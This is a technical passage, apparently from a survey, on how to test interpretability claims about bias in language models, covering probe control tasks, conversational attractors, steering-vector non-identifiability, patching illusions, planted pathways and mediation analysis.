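### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A flexible probe can memorise its examples, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the model. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, as Tumurchuluun and colleagues did. Their probes for stereotypes began to outperform this control at about layer 8 in the three main models. In OLMo 7B, probes in languages other than English did little or no better than the control.

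*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter test, using probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo's hidden states. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

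| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network was much better at memorising. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems most important. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

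Accuracy on the control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, an objection that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises. The hidden states may contain information useful for the control task even when its labels are random, because they still reveal which word is present. The paper's new kind of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on the random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

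More recent work tailors the control to the shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen.

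These controls do not detect restated outputs. In the standard normal example, a probe along w would pass them because it is perfect on the real labels and at chance on shuffled ones. The probe succeeds by using the answer itself, so a suitable control would hold the answer constant. For a biased judge, researchers could choose cued and uncued texts for which the model gave nearly the same probability distribution over scores, then check whether the region still separates them. If it does, the region contains information beyond the score, though possibly only the wording of the cue.

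### Predicting a bias that played no part in the search

The evidence for an internal region is stronger if the region predicts a bias that researchers did not use to find it. Fuentes and Mueller found their direction with sentences about experts and novices that contained no job applications, so it could not have been a summary of hiring decisions. Tam's partisan direction failed this test because it placed neutral prompts on the Republican side, while the model's answers were balanced.

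The prediction should be about the size of the bias, because a direction has only two ends and will match the sign of an effect half the time by chance. For the expertise direction, the test is whether a larger gap in assumed competence between two groups goes with a larger gap in how often the model hires them. Success would rule out circular labels and selection on the outcome, but something else, such as the wording of the prompt, could still affect both the region and the decision.

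### Attractors in conversations

Some maps of "latent space" contain no hidden states. When two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for long enough, they often settle into recurring themes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words, and called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The term describes what the model wrote, although it resembles the terms used for basins and attractors inside a model.

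In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) mapped such patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They used a separate program, SBERT, to convert each finished reply into a vector of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies gradually moved into a region of their own. The same happened when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds, and when they replaced the supporting and opposing roles with neutral ones.

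The researchers measured how separate these regions were by dividing the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread of the model's own. They take a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model passed. But the average squared distance between two sets of points always equals

(distance between their centres)² + spread of the first set + spread of the second set

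The score is therefore above 1 even if the two regions have the same centre, and it equals 2 if they also have the same spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plots and the repeated debates are better evidence that the regions differ.

Different models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together after they debated each other than after each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

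These findings describe only the outputs, because SBERT gives the same text the same vector whichever model wrote it and whatever happened inside that model. If we say that Claude Haiku comments on conversations because its replies lie in a certain region of SBERT's space, we are only repeating that its replies have something in common. The map can still help explain how a conversation develops, since each reply becomes part of the next prompt, but it cannot locate the cause inside either model.

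Similarities between words in a model's outputs may resemble those in its hidden states. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared the two for 5,000 nouns in eight models, using over 17.5 million trials. Similarities computed from the models' choices between words partly matched the hidden-state similarities, and did so better than similarities computed from free word association. But the similarities that other language models shared also explained much of a given model's hidden-state geometry. A match between outputs and hidden states may therefore reflect word meanings that language models have in common, without explaining why one model behaves differently from another.

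To test for an internal attractor, researchers could run the debates with an open model and record its hidden states at a middle layer before each reply. They could use some of the debates to locate a region, then predict where other debates will end from their early turns, and compare these predictions with ones based on SBERT vectors of the same turns. The hidden states would have to predict the endings better than the SBERT vectors do, and moving the hidden states out of the region would have to change where the conversation goes.

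## What steering and removal show about cause

Steering can show that moving hidden states along a direction is enough to change a biased output. An explanation of the bias has to cover how the model produces it without steering, which may not involve that direction.

### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering cannot even single out one direction. Let o be the model's logits, and steer a hidden state h along v with strength α. For small changes, the later layers act roughly like a matrix J that turns a change in the hidden state into a change in the logits. If n is a vector that the later layers ignore, then

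o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Jn = 0

o(h + α(v + n)) ≈ o(h) + αJv + αJn = o(h) + αJv

Because J maps n to zero, adding any multiple of n to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged. The vectors that J maps to zero make up its null space.

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional hidden state and two logits, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

- The vector v = (1, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second alone, so Jv = (1, 0).
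- The vector n = (1, 1, −1) has no effect, because Jn = (1 − 1, 1 − 1) = (0, 0).
- Subtracting n from v gives (0, −1, 1). Its effect is also (1, 0), although it is at right angles to v.

Steering with either of these two vectors has the same effect, but the choice between them matters for measurement. The hidden state (0, 0, 3) has a projection of 0 on the first direction and about 2.1 on the second. A researcher using the first direction would find no bias in this state, while one using the second would find a lot, and steering experiments could not show which of them was right.

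The proof has a gap because J changes from prompt to prompt. For v and v + n to be equivalent in general, adding n would have to leave the later layers' output unchanged on every prompt, and the proof does not show that such a vector exists.

### Do the experiments show a large null space?

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. They then added a random vector of length one, at right angles to the steering vector, and had separate classifiers score the text. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible effect.

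The test would give much the same result in a model with no null space, because a small random vector should change little whether or not the later layers are unaffected by it. If v has a length of 5, for example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only 11 degrees. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that random vector would typically have a component of about 0.016 along any direction chosen in advance, including those that affect formality.

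A harder test in the paper's appendix uses added vectors as long as v. These vectors changed the logits 85 to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as much in Llama, so the later layers clearly responded to them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data because they use a ratio. They divide the change caused by adding a perpendicular vector to v by the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector of equal length. They interpret their ratios of 0.47 to 0.73 as evidence that perpendicular additions have unusually little effect. But geometry alone would put the ratio below 1. If every vector has length L, the first comparison is between hidden states a distance L apart, and the second is between states about √2 × L apart. A model that responded equally to all directions would therefore have a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's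 ratios, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to that. Only Llama's, 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that perpendicular additions have unusually little effect.

One experiment compared two ways of finding a steering direction, the difference in means and the first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet their outputs differed little (Cohen's d = 0.19). This could mean that both vectors work equally well, or that both are so weak that they barely change the text. Comparing each vector's output with unsteered text would help distinguish these explanations.

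The estimate of the null space's size has a similar problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded hidden states for 200 prompts and found that they varied noticeably in about 60 of Llama's 4,096 directions. With one hidden state per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the space would look unused in any model with 4,096 dimensions. The count also doesn't test how later layers would respond to a hidden state outside the observed directions. The null-space argument is a good reason not to treat a steering vector as *the* representation of a bias, but the experiments do not establish how many other vectors would work equally well.

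### Why random directions still fail as controls

In several of the bias studies, random directions had far less effect than the learned one, which is consistent with the claim that many directions are equivalent. If v + n has the same effect as v, then n has no effect by itself, and a random control uses something close to n without v. In the small example, steering along (1, 1, −1) would change nothing, while steering along v would raise the first logit by 1 whether or not that vector was added.

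If adding a random vector of the same size as v doesn't change the output, we can rule out that any vector of that size would have changed it. Other vectors that share the part of v responsible for the change could still have the same effect. The test also doesn't show whether the model's activations normally move along v when it produces the bias.

### Patching that wakes a dormant pathway

To patch along a direction v, researchers replace a hidden state's projection onto v with its value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. This can happen even though patching uses values from real runs, which makes it seem safer than steering.

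Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which equals x. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first is disconnected, because it carries x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

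Now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0).

- The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), with projections of 3.54 and 0.71.
- The difference of 2.83, multiplied by v, is (2, 2, 0).
- The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the third unit. The patch took information about the input from the disconnected unit and wrote it into the dormant second unit, which stays at 0 in an ordinary run.

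They found a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to predict the name "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name first appeared, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part.

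Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to look for a direction that would switch the signal when patched. They searched inside that feed-forward block and, separately, in the hidden state after layer 8. The block has 3,072 internal numbers, but its output weights reduce them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in logits. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name leads on average.

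| What was patched | Inside the feed-forward block | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that affects the next step | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that does not | 0% | 13.9% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the hidden state, the next step means the three attention heads that do most of the copying.)

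Inside the block, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the hidden state, every patch worked except that of the disconnected part. The researchers found an even stronger direction inside the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the block has learned.

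Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the hidden state, because all the information at a token has to pass through it. They found no direction there that all the later components ignore. This is also evidence against the large, exact null space that Venkatesh and Kurapath assume.

### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the "illusions" are real facts about how networks spread information over many units. They point out that even the third unit of the copying network, which carries the input to the output, has a disconnected part. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that patching along the second part alone changes the output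 from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by the same test this direction would be an illusion too.

The figure of 1.8 depends on using the second part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the second part to that length gives an output of 5. But the corrected test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because this network's output responds to only one direction and the connected part of any vector lies along it. The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network, which supports the reply's wider point that a disconnected part does not prove an illusion.

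Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence from real models. The patch inside GPT-2's feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall of about 50% in the right name's lead over the wrong one can be trivial if the lead was tiny, as when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this, noting that the right name usually starts about 33 times as likely as the wrong one and that several components often share a signal. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed recalled facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts.

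### Planted pathways

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that difference-in-means patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all create unnatural hidden states. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway.

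Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. They ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. When the task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase about a king or a queen, 81 to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on planted pathways, except with one type of pathway that was hard to exploit. When the task was to choose between "is" and "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

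Rejecting patched states that lie far from natural ones was worse than guessing at identifying misleading successes on the pronoun task, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, because the misleading successes lay closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen's test uses neurons later in the model. It forces them back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This identified misleading successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. The test became unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

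In unaltered models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including difference-in-means patches, failed the test. However, when the researchers barred a search in Qwen from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on "is" and "are" looked suspicious. Natural pathways that the test can detect therefore seem rare for ordinary methods. But the test caught at most 2.6% of cases that involved only unusual combinations, so those could be common and go undetected.

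Most of the bias studies are less exposed to this problem because they used differences in means or probes instead of searching for whatever changes the answer. The trained vectors for self-preference in judges are more exposed because they were optimised to change the judge's vote.

### Verb preferences: an encoded signal and its use

An intervention on a signal can work even when the signal does not produce the expected effect by itself. English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form. People and language models tend to repeat a form they have just encountered. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) collected hidden states at the verb after several example sentences and averaged them for each combination of verb and form. They then added the resulting vectors while Llama 2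 13B processed a new sentence. From layer 15 onwards, these vectors made the model favour the form used in the examples.

The researchers then found the direction within these vectors that best predicted each verb's own preference, and edited the verbs' values along it in three ways. Without edits, examples with a verb that favours "to" increased the model's preference for "to" more than examples with other verbs did. Reversing each verb's preference reversed this relationship. Giving all the verbs the same preference, at either extreme, almost eliminated the differences between verbs. The output followed the edited value in both directions and by degrees, which is better evidence of cause than a single large edit would be.

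The second signal was surprise. If b is a verb's preference for "to", from 0 to 1, and s is 1 when the example used "to" and 0 when it did not, the signed error is

e = b − s

A verb with b = 0.2 in a sentence with "to" gives an error of e = −0.8, a large surprise. Full example sentences affect a model more when they are surprising. The steering vectors contained this error, and editing it changed the output from layer 15 onwards. But unedited vectors had a weaker effect when the examples were surprising, following the verb's preference.

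Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain the error signal but that the model does not use it when it produces the new sentence. Their edits show that the signal can affect the output, so the conclusion applies only to unedited vectors. They also acknowledge that the error depends largely on which form the example used, so editing the signal may work partly by switching the form. Even so, if they had run only the editing experiment, they would have had good reason to credit the signal with an effect that it does not ordinarily have.

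### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

Steering can fail even when a direction is relevant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that across 36 datasets, steering worked better and moved fewer individual examples the wrong way when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the difference in means. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of separation correlate with steering success in several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

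Such measures predict averages better than single cases. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards 100 concepts and recorded how strong the steering had to be before each concept appeared in the text. For every prompt, they also computed the difference between the model's hidden states with and without an instruction to use the concept. Prompts with similar differences did not need similar steering strengths (correlation of −0.034).

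One proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. Two prompts can then have the same overall difference but different mixtures of concepts behind it, just as 5 can be 4 + 1 or 2 + 3. A steering vector that helps with one mixture may hinder the other. The near-zero correlation is consistent with this explanation, but also with a relationship too complicated for cosine similarity to capture.

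In research on bias, an average effect may hide opposite effects on individual outputs. If steering lowers a judge's score by 2 points on 70% of answers and raises it by 1 point on the rest, the average fall is 1.1 points. Researchers should report how many outputs moved each way, as well as the average.

### What stronger evidence looks like

A convincing intervention should both create the bias in unbiased cases and undo it in biased ones. In the mortgage study, steering Gemma 3 12B reliably created the bias but did not reliably undo it.

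The changes should also be about as large as those the model makes itself. The studies of assumed competence and mortgage decisions both used much larger pushes, which Liu and Chen's results show to be risky. They applied directions found before they planted any pathways, at up to four times their natural size. In the two Pythia models, 39 to 63% of the successes on the pronoun task then depended mainly on the planted pathways, again excluding the type that was hard to exploit. A small push can instead miss a direction that matters, because later layers may cancel the push.

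Removal should eliminate the bias and leave everything else intact. For a judge, that means cued answers get the scores they would have received without the cue, uncued answers keep their scores, and the judge still ranks good answers above bad ones. If the bias persists after removal, the result is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

The most informative measure is mediation, the share of a cue's effect that passes through the region. Patching grew out of this idea, which comes from statistics. Return to the answers with "Sent from my phone" at the end, and let Y(x, m) be the average score when

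- x is 1 if the answer has the phone line and 0 if it does not, and
- m is 1 if each hidden state has the projection on v that it would have with the line, and 0 if it has the projection it would have without it.

Then

total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

share by removal = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] / total effect

share by insertion = [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] / total effect

Suppose answers average 6.0 without the line and 5.2 with it, a total effect of −0.8. If resetting the projection with the line present raises the average to 5.8, the share by removal is (5.8 − 5.2) / 0.8 = 75%, as in the opening example. If we instead leave the line out and set the projection to the value the line would have caused, and the average is 5.7, the share by insertion is (5.7 − 6.0) / −0.8 = 37.5%.

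The two shares differ because the direction has a bigger effect when the rest of the hidden state also reflects the phone line. Steering alone would measure only the weaker effect and ablation only the stronger one, so researchers should report both shares. They should also average the scores before dividing, because an answer whose score barely changed would give a huge or meaningless share.

Mediation uses projections from matching prompts, so the changes are realistic in size, but they can still activate a dormant pathway. On this measure, the direction inside GPT-2's feed-forward block would have appeared to carry almost half of the effect. The warning sign was that patching the whole block had a much smaller effect. If a direction appears to carry much more of an effect than the component that contains it, either the patch has activated a dormant pathway or something else in the component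 normally cancels the direction's effect.

A direction can also mediate a high share of a bias for trivial reasons. At the last layer, the difference between two answers' readout vectors carries 100% of any bias in the choice between them, whatever its cause. Mediation is therefore most informative in earlier layers, where the cue could still affect the answer by other routes.
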